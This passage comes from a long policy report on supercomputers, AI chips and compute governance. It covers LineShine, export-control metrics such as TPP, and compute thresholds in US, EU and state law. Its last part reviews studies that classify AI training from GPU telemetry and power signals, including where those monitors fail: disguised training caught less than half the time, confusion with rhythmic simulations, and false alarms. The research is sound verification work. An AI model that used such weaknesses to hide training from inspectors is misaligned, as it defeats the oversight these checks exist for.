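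An agreement that exempted Mission as a stockpile computer would also exempt its Starlight partition. It could instead exempt only the Ranger partition, but Los Alamos wants the partitions to share work, with AI models and simulations using each other's results. The narrower exemption would so leave part of the weapons programme under the agreement's limits, which the US government would probably resist.

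### Chips that keep double precision

Discovery, the second machine in the AMD deal, is to succeed Frontier and will use the MI430X, AMD's alternative to the MI455X for customers who want fast native FP64. Alice Recoque, a planned exascale machine in France, will also use it, so there is some demand for such a chip outside the United States.

The MI430X is for AI as well as science. It supports the small AI formats, and AMD also offers it to governments that want their own AI computers. Discovery's users will get both FP64 and AI capacity.

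Japan is relying more on software. RIKEN is designing FugakuNEXT with Fujitsu and Nvidia, targeting more than 600 × 10^18 FP8 operations per second, counting the doubled rate for matrices with many zeros. It has also been preparing scientists for emulation. At a FugakuNEXT seminar in August 2025, Ozaki (2025) explained the method to developers of scientific applications in *Ozaki Scheme I*. On a slide about the method's memory use and its trouble with wide-ranging inputs, Ozaki wrote, "We never think this technique is perfectly useful." RIKEN's new RIKYU machine, on the November 2026 list, uses GB200 chips. These still have a useful amount of native FP64, so scientists could run a program with and without emulation and compare the results.

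### LineShine, a supercomputer without accelerators

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 and kept it in November. It is the first Chinese machine to lead the list since 2017. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports an HPL speed of 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second, about 80% of the machine's theoretical peak, and a power draw of 42.2 megawatts. El Capitan is about 18% slower but draws only about 30 megawatts.

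US export controls kept the Shenzhen centre from buying American GPUs, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). The controls only partly explain the all-CPU design, because Chinese companies make GPUs too. One of the new systems on the November list, built for China Telecom's cloud, uses GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese company. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, says an all-CPU machine is relatively simple. Programs don't have to pass work between two kinds of processor, and the main limits are space and electricity, which China can provide. Morgan says the centre designed the LX2 processor with Huawei.

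*CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on brain simulation, reports that LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each. Each processor has 304 cores, 32 gigabytes of fast memory that delivers about 4 trillion bytes per second, and 256 gigabytes of slower memory. The cores also have matrix units, which offer about four times the FP64 speed of the processor's vector units, according to *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on adapting a plasma simulation to an LX2 pilot system. Although LineShine has no accelerators, most of its peak speed comes from these matrix units, the kind of circuit that made accelerators good at AI.

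LineShine is especially good at memory-bound work. Its combined memory bandwidth is about 181 petabytes per second, about a quarter less than El Capitan's, yet it scores 26% higher than El Capitan on the HPCG benchmark. Fugaku, Japan's older CPU-only machine, ranks third on HPCG but only ninth on HPL. These results support Los Alamos's decision to keep CPUs for its sparse calculations, although HPCG is simpler than a weapons code.

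### What LineShine is worth for AI

LineShine's HPL-MxP score, 7.92 × 10^18 operations per second, is only 3.6 times its HPL score, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan. TOP500 attributes LineShine's low ratio to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. Two factors determine it:

HPL-MxP / HPL = (16-bit peak / FP64 peak) × (share of peak reached on HPL-MxP / share of peak reached on HPL)

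The LX2 handles FP64, FP32, FP16 and INT8, according to *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), a paper on a materials simulation. The paper gives an FP64 peak of 60.3 trillion operations per second but no FP16 peak. Two other CPU-only supercomputers, Fugaku and China's newest Sunway machine, have FP16 peaks four times as high as their FP64 peaks, according to *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). If the LX2 has the same ratio, LineShine's FP16 peak is about 10.9 × 10^18 operations per second. Its HPL-MxP score would be 72% of that peak. Its HPL score is 80% of its FP64 peak, so the ratio between the two scores would be 4 × (72% / 80%), which is the observed 3.6.

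The ratio therefore measures how a machine divides its circuits between the two kinds of arithmetic, not how much AI work it can do. A large ratio can result from weak FP64 performance. SoftBank's CHIE-4 has the highest ratio on the list, at 24.4, but the four fastest machines on HPL-MxP are three exascale machines and LineShine.

LineShine's estimated FP16 peak equals that of about 11,000 H100 chips, compared with 46,000 for El Capitan. If LineShine trained neural networks at the same share of its HPL-MxP speed as the two Frontier runs used in the earlier El Capitan estimate, it would need about three to four days for 10^24 operations and nine months to a year for 10^26. It would also use about three times as much electricity as El Capitan for the same mixed-precision work, based on the power each machine draws during HPL. The published descriptions of the LX2 don't mention FP8, which has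 doubled the speed of many AI chips.

A Chinese company with access to modern GPUs would have little reason to train a language model on LineShine. But LineShine would be a useful alternative under an agreement that shut down GPU clusters and ignored CPUs.

### A neural network trained on LineShine

Zhou, Wang and colleagues have already used LineShine to train a network that predicts the forces between atoms (*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, 2026). A simulation can use those forces to move the atoms without solving the quantum equations at every step. The network has 11.5 billion weights and uses 2.9 billion of them for any one calculation. They trained it on 473 million arrangements of atoms, including crystals, molecules and catalysts.

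The training reached 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second on 12.4 million of LineShine's cores, or 24% of their FP32 peak. Zhou and colleagues say this network needs FP32 to keep simulations stable. Its training also takes about twice as much computation as usual. The network predicts an energy, and the force on an atom is the rate at which that energy changes as the atom moves. To improve the forces, the program has to calculate how this rate changes with each of the network's weights.

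At the throughput that Zhou and colleagues report, one pass through the data would take about 10 hours, or some 4 × 10^22 operations. That would exceed the lowest proposed compute threshold, 10^22, although the result is a tool for chemistry and materials science. If an agreement counted only operations on GPUs, the same training run would not count on LineShine but would count on the other machine in the study, which has about 45,000 GPUs and reached 1.0 × 10^18 operations per second.

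None of the Chinese systems near the top of the TOP500 is a GPU machine of that size. Morgan names two other Chinese exascale machines that have never appeared in official results and suspects there are more. Submitting to the TOP500 is voluntary, so an inspector couldn't use it as a register of the world's scientific computers.

### The fewest new systems on record

The November 2026 TOP500 had 27 new systems, 5.4% of the total and the fewest in the list's 33-year history. The top ten didn't change. 东方财富网 counts 28 new systems, compared with 43 in June 2026 and 153 in November 2018. The list's total HPL speed still grew by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 × 10^18 operations per second.

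The organisers of the TOP500 see this as a sign that growth has moved to AI data centres, according to Открытые системы and 翁. They also see a shift from machines built for record-breaking calculations to machines that serve many users at once. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, likewise writes that AI data centres are absorbing new hardware while traditional supercomputers have become a lower priority. 翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI capacity exceeds 15 million H100-equivalents. El Capitan amounts to about 0.3% of that.

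But the list alone can't show that AI companies are taking chips that laboratories would otherwise have bought. Part of the decline comes from owners who no longer submit results. The number of Chinese systems fell from 173 in November 2021 to 18 in November 2026, and the number of industrial systems fell from 258 to 146. AI companies also have little reason to interrupt their work to run a double-precision benchmark. The Next Platform (2025) made a similar point a year earlier, when the list had 45 new machines and the owners of many other large machines had not submitted results. Morgan, also writing before the November list, blamed the slower growth of supercomputing mainly on budgets.

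AI demand probably explains some of the fall since June, because laboratories and AI companies compete for the same chips and factories. But the evidence so far mostly shows that AI computing grew quickly while scientific computing grew slowly.

### Merging or dividing

The new systems suggest that scientific supercomputers and AI machines increasingly use the same hardware. Of the 28 new systems that 东方财富网 counts, 23 have accelerators and 14 have Blackwell GPUs, while 24 of the 28 systems that dropped off the list had only CPUs. On the whole list, 291 systems now have accelerators, up from 275 in June. Scientists are also adapting their programs to AI hardware, using emulation in Japan and the LX2's matrix units in China.

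The argument that scientific and AI computing are dividing is based on what the newest chips do well. AMD now makes one chip for AI and another that keeps double-precision (FP64) arithmetic, and Nvidia's B300 has almost no FP64. Los Alamos wants CPUs for its hardest simulations. LineShine leads the world in double precision, but the largest AI clusters have on the order of a hundred times its estimated AI capacity.

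Some AI chips are becoming poor at traditional simulation, but the chips that scientists buy remain good at AI. Even the LX2, the weakest of them for AI, has an estimated 77% of the FP16 speed of Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020. An agreement could therefore use a lack of FP64 to identify some chips as mainly for AI, but it could hardly identify any as purely scientific.

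## 2015 to 2026: laws that count operations, and how they treat science

### Tianhe-2 and the Entity List

The export controls that kept American GPUs out of LineShine go back to a dispute over Tianhe-2, an earlier Chinese supercomputer. China's National University of Defense Technology built it with about 32,000 Intel Xeon CPUs and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, and it led the TOP500 from June 2013. HotHardware's *US Government Rejects Intel’s Attempt For Easy Xeon Processor Design Win* gives its peak speed as 55 × 10^15 operations per second. Its owners planned to raise this past 110 × 10^15 in 2015, largely with new Intel chips, according to MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban*.

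In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to supply those chips, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Intel applied, and the department refused. In February 2015 the government put the university and three national supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US exporters may not supply without a licence. They were chosen by a committee with members from the Commerce, State, Energy and Defense departments and occasionally the Treasury, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. The committee said it believed that Tianhe-2 and an older machine, Tianhe-1A, were helping with "nuclear explosive activities".

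The refusal depended on the user and the suspected purpose, so Intel could still sell the same processors to other Chinese customers. A general exemption for stockpile simulation would have reversed US policy, which treated weapons simulation as a reason to deny China a computer.

The refusal probably delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by two or three years. Engineers replaced its Xeon Phis with a Chinese accelerator, and by 2018 the upgraded machine ran HPL at 61 × 10^15 operations per second. But China had made up for any delay by June 2016, when Sunway TaihuLight, a new machine with Chinese processors, took first place on the TOP500 at 93 × 10^15.

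In June 2019 the government added five more organisations to the list, all involved in exascale computing, including the computer maker Sugon and the chip designer Higon. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* notes that exascale machines have uses in nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defence. The government added another seven in April 2021, including the Shenzhen centre that now houses LineShine. A listing covers the whole organisation, so if a centre simulates both weapons and typhoons, an exporter needs a licence for parts used in either job.

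### Two tests in the rules of October 2022

In October 2022 the US government began to control exports of the hardware itself, as well as exports to named users. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change by stating that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to develop AI for military decisions and surveillance. The bureau also wrote that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it harder to tell which items were for prohibited uses, something exporters don't have to determine under a rule based on performance.

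The first test defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 × 10^15 operations per second in FP64, or 200 × 10^15 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is the volume of racks 6.5 feet high covering a floor 80 feet square. The volume limit was presumably meant to separate tightly packed machines from servers spread over a large site. Anyone who knows that an item covered by the rule will go into such a machine in China needs a licence, which the bureau normally refuses. The usual exception for replacement parts doesn't apply.

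The test uses the number formats of traditional science, but it also covers AI clusters. About 1,500 of Nvidia's H200 chips reach the FP64 limit, whatever they are running, as do about 1,660 of LineShine's LX2 processors. The FP32 limit matters for chips like the B300, which performs 1.2 trillion FP64 operations per second. It would take 83,000 B300s to reach the FP64 limit, more than fit in the volume even at 72 to a rack, so a test in FP64 alone would have missed every B300 cluster. Fewer than 3,000 B300s reach the FP32 limit.

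The second test applies to single chips. As first written, it covered any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 billion bytes per second or more, if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. The rule gives 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits as examples that just reach 4,800.

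The bureau expected 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the chip test and only five from the control on supercomputers and chip factories. It evidently thought the chip test would affect far more trade, though the second figure may also be low because exporters see little point in applying for a licence the government is almost sure to refuse.

### Total Processing Performance

Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections, which took them below the 600-billion-byte limit. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped that limit and gave the score a name, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

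TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bits in each number

The exporter does this calculation for every format the chip supports and keeps the highest result. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets. The doubled speeds that some chips reach on matrices with many zeros don't count.

El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, scores 1,961.2 × 8 = 15,690 in FP8 and 122.6 × 64 = 7,846 in FP64. The LX2 scores 60.3 × 64 = 3,859 in FP64. The table adds other chips, using the peak speeds of their matrix units. The LX2's second figure assumes, as in the earlier estimate, that it is four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64.

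| Chip | TPP from FP64 alone | TPP from an AI format |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 6,125 | 6,128 (FP16) |
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 7,846 | 15,690 (FP8) |
| AMD MI355X (Lux) | 5,030 | 40,000 (FP8) |
| Nvidia A100 | 1,248 | 4,992 (INT8) |
| Nvidia H200 | 4,288 | 15,832 (FP8) |
| Nvidia B300 | 77 | 36,000 (FP8) |
| LX2 (LineShine) | 3,859 | about 3,900 (FP16) |

Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed in a longer format. On most AI chips, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so the score stays the same. But the multiplication also means that the limit covers chips built for science. Any chip that does 75 trillion FP64 operations per second reaches the limit of 4,800, even if it can't run a neural network at a useful speed. All three AMD chips in the table pass 4,800 on FP64 alone, and Frontier's accelerator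 gets almost the same score in FP64 as in FP16. AMD would still need a licence to sell the MI300A to China if it removed every AI format from the chip.

No chip of that kind is on the market, because buyers want the AI formats too. TPP also restricts FP64 less than it may appear to. An FP64 multiplier takes up about as much silicon as twenty FP16 multipliers, but each FP64 operation adds only four times as much to the score as an FP16 operation, so devoting more of a chip to FP64 usually lowers its TPP. The 2006 export formula had the opposite fault, since it counted only 64-bit arithmetic.

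The 2023 rule also set a second limit, to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is subject to the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 5.92 per square millimetre of silicon. The LX2's TPP is below 4,800, but the chip would exceed the second limit if its silicon covered less than about 650 square millimetres. US rules could then class it as an advanced AI chip, even though China's engineers designed it for a machine without accelerators.

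A Chinese centre that designs its own processor must also find a factory to make it. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to screen new customers more carefully under "objective, bright-line rules". A factory must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. Evidence that can rebut this presumption includes the chip's transistor count but not its intended use in climate research or weather forecasting.

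### Executive Order 14110 and El Capitan

The United States also tried to track large computers at home. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on AI models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They also had to report any cluster of machines in one data centre that had connections of more than 100 billion bits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A cluster of that size, running at 35% of its peak, would do 10^26 operations in about a month.

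The order didn't say which number format to use. For a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, such as the one xAI had in 2024, the answer decided the matter: its peak was 0.99 × 10^20 operations per second in FP16 and 1.98 × 10^20 in FP8. El Capitan's connections carry 200 billion bits per second to each chip, so it met the condition on networking. Whether it met the condition on speed also depends on the method of counting:

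| Way of counting El Capitan's peak | 10^20 operations per second | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, matrix units | 0.06 | no |
| BF16 | 0.45 | no |
| FP8 | 0.90 | no |
| FP8, at the doubled rate for matrices with many zeros | 1.81 | yes |

In FP8, El Capitan would need about 4,900 more chips to reach 10^20, slightly more than the total in Tuolumne, its smaller relative at Livermore. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules that would have settled the question by excluding the doubled rate. They would also have raised the networking condition to 300 billion bits per second, which El Capitan meets if the connections of a four-chip node are added together but not if each chip is counted separately. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rules.

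The order had no general exemption for science, and its strictest threshold applied to biology. A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins, came under the reporting rules at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, because the drafters feared that such a model could help someone design a pathogen. A general exemption for science would have excluded the models that worried them most. In June 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model that took about 10^24 operations to train, roughly ten times the biological threshold.

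The first threshold counts only operations used to train a model, so simulating a warhead or a hurricane never counts towards it, however many operations the simulation takes. The second measures a machine's capacity, which is the same whether the machine is training a large model or running a climate code.

### What present laws leave out

Rules now in force or about to take effect still differ in this way. The European and state laws in the table count the operations used to train a model, while the American export rules measure hardware capacity.

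| Rule | What it measures | What it leaves out | The exclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | operations used to train a general-purpose model, with extra duties above 10^25 | models made only for scientific research; systems used only for defence or national security | purpose |
| California's SB 53 | operations used to train a general-purpose model, above 10^26 | smaller models; for some duties, developers with revenue of $500 million or less | amount, and the user's size |
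| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | as in California | as in California; also academic research at accredited universities | amount, user and purpose |
| US chip export rules | TPP of each chip, in total and per square millimetre | slower chips; buyers outside the restricted countries | chip and user |
| US supercomputer rule | FP64 or FP32 speed within a given volume | smaller machines; machines outside the restricted countries | amount and location |
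| US data-centre rule (November 2026) | combined TPP available to customers from restricted countries | smaller amounts; commercial recommender systems | amount, user and purpose |

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest exclusions. It doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, or to research on any model before it goes on the market. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A French weapons laboratory and a private contractor working for it would both be exempt for that work.

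The words "sole" and "exclusively" make these exclusions much narrower. A developer who sells one model to an army and to hospitals has to comply with the Act for the hospitals. A chatbot that scientists use for research isn't exempt if its developer also offers it to everyone else, as OpenAI does with o3, which Los Alamos uses on classified data. If Los Alamos were in Europe, the defence exclusion would cover its use of o3, but OpenAI would still have its duties as the developer.

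A weather network such as ORBIT hardly needs the research exclusion, because it isn't a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. ORBIT can do neither, and its training took about 5 × 10^21 operations. If a national weather service put a much larger successor into daily use, that model might lose the research exclusion, but it still wouldn't be general-purpose.

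The Act counts only floating-point operations towards its 10^25 threshold, so training in INT8 would not count. This has little practical effect at present, because INT8 works poorly for training. California and New York count both integer and floating-point operations, as Executive Order 14110 did.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no special provision for research. It applies to models trained on broad data and designed for many different tasks, so it doesn't cover emulators or networks for chemistry. A university that trained a large general-purpose model would be subject to it, and the law's $500 million limit on annual revenue wouldn't necessarily help, since several universities take in far more than that. Few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so for now the threshold has much the same effect as a research exemption.

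SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from lawful federal government activity. The exclusion is relevant to El Capitan, which is in California. Even without it, constitutional limits on a state's power over federal operations would probably protect Livermore if it used the machine to train a weapons-programme model above the 10^26 threshold.

The New York legislature explicitly exempted universities, which California's law does not do, but only to the extent that they are doing academic research. A university that trained a model for a company might therefore not qualify. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, is not a university, so it would have to rely on the 10^26 threshold or on its federal status.

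### The chip rules in late 2026

The US government has been more willing to exempt small amounts of computing than to exempt science. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country. It listed better climate modelling among the benefits of AI, but based its exemption on the quantity of computing bought, so no one had to decide what counted as research. Most buyers could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and the White House said that this would cover nearly all orders from universities and research organisations. The limit would have been too low for a leading scientific computer such as El Capitan, whose chips total 723 million TPP. The Trump administration never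 enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

In January 2026, the US government relaxed its controls on exporting some chips to China. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), officials review applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 trillion bytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. The MI300A, at 15,690 TPP and 5.3 trillion bytes per second, is also under both limits. The change extends to the control on supercomputers, so a Chinese weather centre could in principle apply for the MI300A, which the United States uses to simulate its nuclear warheads.

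An applicant must certify that the controls on military users don't prohibit the sale, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. The laboratory checks that their speed and memory match the application, but it can't check what the buyer will run on them, which was the problem with IBM's sale to Arzamas-16 in the 1990s. The limit on memory bandwidth is new in this context, and it affects science as well as AI because most simulations are memory-bound. It excludes the B200, B300 and MI355X, which each read about 8 trillion bytes per second.

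Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the US government had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a licence to supply the chips themselves to any buyer with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China or another restricted country, wherever the chips were going.

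The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends this principle to rented computing. It requires a licence for advanced chips in a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to such customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total of 12 million TPP, equivalent to 758 H200s. At 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips would take about six weeks to do 10^24 operations and 12 years to do 10^26. The rule therefore stops restricted customers from renting enough computing to train a leading model, but still lets them train smaller ones.

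It also leaves more room for AI versions of science than for the original simulations. The 512 H100s that ran STRATA, the emulator of the SCREAM climate model, total 8.1 million TPP, so a Chinese institute could rent as many without a licence. SCREAM itself ran on 32,768 of Frontier's accelerators, which total about 200 million TPP. An institute would need about 17 times the limit to run it at that speed, even though SCREAM, unlike STRATA, is not a neural network.

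Two other features of the rule address problems that a science exemption would face. The rule covers later changes of use, so a data centre operator needs a licence if it starts serving restricted customers after the chips arrive. A comparable clause in a compute agreement would apply to a machine like El Capitan, which moved from open science to weapons work within months. The rule also adds together data centres that share work and data as a unified whole. This would cover a training run split between closely linked sites, but perhaps not federated learning like Chandler's, in which the sites need little contact.

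The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Its summary lists an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States, if the exporter reports the sale, but none for research. A Brazilian climate institute would therefore need a licence for chips that an American cloud company could install in Brazil without one.

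The only purpose the bureau exempts from the data-centre rule is commercial recommender systems, which choose products and posts for users of online shops and social media. It reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. Weather forecasters could say the same of their models, but large companies back recommender systems, and the bureau may also worry that a machine sold for forecasting could simulate weapons. A data centre that relies on the exemption has to know what its customers are running, but recommender systems, like language models, are neural networks that run on GPUs.

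## 2022 to 2026: experiments in telling AI from science by outside signals

An exemption that depends on purpose works only if someone can check what a computer is doing. In the 1990s, US officials who visited an exported machine could confirm only that it was there. Inspectors today could ask to read the programs, but AI companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and weapons laboratories would almost certainly refuse. Researchers have therefore tested workload classification, which tries to identify the kind of program a chip is running from outside signals such as power use.

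### What an outsider can observe

| Signal | How often recent studies read it | Weakness for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings of power, temperature, memory use and activity | once a second | the operator's software reports them |
| Current in a chip's power cable | 200,000 to 10 million times a second | each chip needs its own probe |
| Power drawn by a whole building | 2 to 20 times a second, in simulations | one signal mixes many programs |
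| Network traffic | every packet, in proposals | cables need taps, and the data may be secret |
| Operations counted by the chip | varies | chipmakers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering |

Power is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide to the number of operations. Leaving aside what a chip uses when idle,

power = operations per second × energy per operation

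and the energy depends on the number format and on how much data the chip has to move. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a chip may run at anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak speed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that power alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests the number format as a further clue, since low precision may be more common in AI than in other work. FP64 emulation makes that clue less reliable.

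Changes in power over time are more informative, because training repeats the same steps for each batch of examples. In the forward pass, the program runs the batch through the network, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. In the backward pass, it works back from the error to find how each weight contributed to it, which takes about four more. It then updates the weights. The update does only a few operations on each number it fetches, so it is memory-bound, and the chip draws less power during this step.

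When many chips train one network, they must combine their results before each update. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model training as a cycle of calculation and data exchange that repeats about once a second. In their model, the chips calculate for 55% to 80% of the time, and power falls by roughly 30% while they exchange data.

Inference usually lacks this rhythm because it has only the forward pass and chatbot requests arrive irregularly. Simulations often have their own rhythm because, at each time step, the chips calculate new values for their cells and then exchange the values along the edges with neighbouring chips. A steady rhythm could therefore come from AI or a simulation, so a classifier has to rely on finer details of its shape and timing.

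### Classifying from the chip's own readings

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster of Nvidia V100s and invited others to classify them. Each recording had seven measurements, including power, temperature and memory use. Using a minute from the middle of each job, the best of the team's own methods correctly identified which of 26 types of neural network the job used 93% of the time. When the methods used the first minute instead, none did better than 83%, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in a similar way.

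All the labelled jobs were neural networks, so the challenge tested whether classifiers could identify which network was running, not whether they could tell a network from a simulation. Ansari cites 95% accuracy in identifying AI training for classifiers trained on such data. If that figure comes from the labelled jobs, it has the same limitation.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, included other kinds of work. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and recorded nine of the chip's own readings once a second:

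| Kind of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| AI training | 867 |
| AI inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video | 36 |
| Idle chip | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a set of several hundred decision trees that vote on the answer, then classified each window as training or not. It was right for 98.2% of windows, catching 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others. A classifier trained on data from eight of the GPU models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, so inspectors might not need to train a new one for every new chip.

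Rahman and Tajdari chose these readings because collecting them doesn't slow the chip down. An earlier method that read more detailed counters made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. Rahman and Tajdari also tested a simpler measure, the number of operations per byte fetched from memory. On that measure, 101 of 286 ways of running networks without training them fell within the range for training, so inspectors still need the pattern over time.

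### Classifying from the power cable or the electricity meter

An external probe does not rely on the operator's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cable of a single H200 and took 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 language models during inference or one of three kinds of training. The other 250 covered 25 kinds of non-AI work, counting idling as one.

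A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The update was the most recognisable part of training because it causes a brief, deep dip in the current. The probe took about 10 million readings per second, but accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many, so cheaper equipment might be good enough.

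In both studies, disguised training was harder to detect, and in the hardest cases the classifiers caught less than half of it.

A large data centre would need tens of thousands of such probes. Kimpson and colleagues asked whether one meter for the whole building could replace them. Companies don't share measurements at that scale, so the team simulated a data centre's power use. Their program looks for a fluctuation in power that repeats about once per second and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings per second.

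This test compared training with inference, not with scientific computing. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated several other loads that rise and fall much as training does. One represented a non-AI program that repeats the same calculation, and the detectors classified all 200 recordings of it as training. The result shows that a power meter can't distinguish two programs whose power use rises and falls in the same pattern. But the team made this load by slightly smoothing the training pattern, so the test doesn't show how many real simulations would cause false alarms.

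Some scientific programs may well have that rhythm. STRATA, the neural network that imitates the SCREAM climate model, simulates 741 days per day of computing in ten-minute steps. That is 1.2 steps per second, within the range of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second that Kimpson and colleagues assume for AI training. STRATA also blends its tiles at each step, so its chips probably alternate between calculating and exchanging data. Nobody has published a measurement of whether power would fall far enough between steps to trigger an alarm.

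### How much science the experiments included

The 65 scientific runs in the June study were short. All 1,404 runs took a total of about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five GPU-minutes each, and none used more than eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari give Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies that attract one another as examples of the scientific work. SCREAM, by contrast, takes about a month on most of Frontier to simulate 40 years.

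The study's overall rates also say little about how well the classifier handled scientific runs, which were only 12% of the runs that weren't training. If every run counted equally, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would amount to about 16 of the 537 non-training runs. Depending on how many of those 16 were scientific, the classifier could have mistaken anywhere from none to a quarter of the scientific runs for training.

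Gargiulo and Kulp list their 25 non-AI workloads. Apart from the idle chip, each is one small operation repeated for the whole recording, such as sorting, copying memory, a Fourier transform or multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. None is a complete simulation program. A weapons or climate code runs many such operations at every step, exchanges data between chips and regularly saves its results. Some of the listed operations, including softmax, are also common parts of neural networks.

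The list includes matrix multiplication in FP16, BF16 and INT8, which is relevant to scientists who use emulation. The classifier mislabelled only about 30 of 930 recordings, so it must have labelled most of the non-AI work correctly, though not necessarily the 40 recordings of matrix multiplication. Neither study tested a scientific program that uses FP64 emulation. The version of the June classifier that first separates AI from other work relies heavily on memory use, power draw and sustained activity in the matrix units. A materials code that runs through Ozaki-II could look like AI by those measures.

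Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, cites three earlier studies that identified programs on real supercomputers by their power use. These studies assumed that the operator had nothing to hide, which would be true of many scientific centres. A more useful test for an exemption would run complete climate and materials codes on thousands of chips, with and without emulation, alongside AI training on the same machine.

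Even a perfect classifier would leave open how to treat a climate model that is a neural network, such as ORBIT. A good detector should flag ORBIT's training as training, but no power recording can settle whether it also counts as science. The workloads named in the two studies include language, image and speech models, but no weather or climate models. Tang and colleagues did include SchNet and DimeNet, two networks that chemists use to predict molecular properties. They labelled these by their design, as they did the image and language networks, and didn't ask whether a classifier could recognise them as scientific.

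### False alarms

Undeclared training would presumably be rare at a scientific centre, and that makes even a small error rate a problem. Suppose that a centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are undeclared AI training. With the June study's rates,

true alarms = 10 × 98.9% ≈ 10

false alarms = 990 × 3.06% ≈ 30

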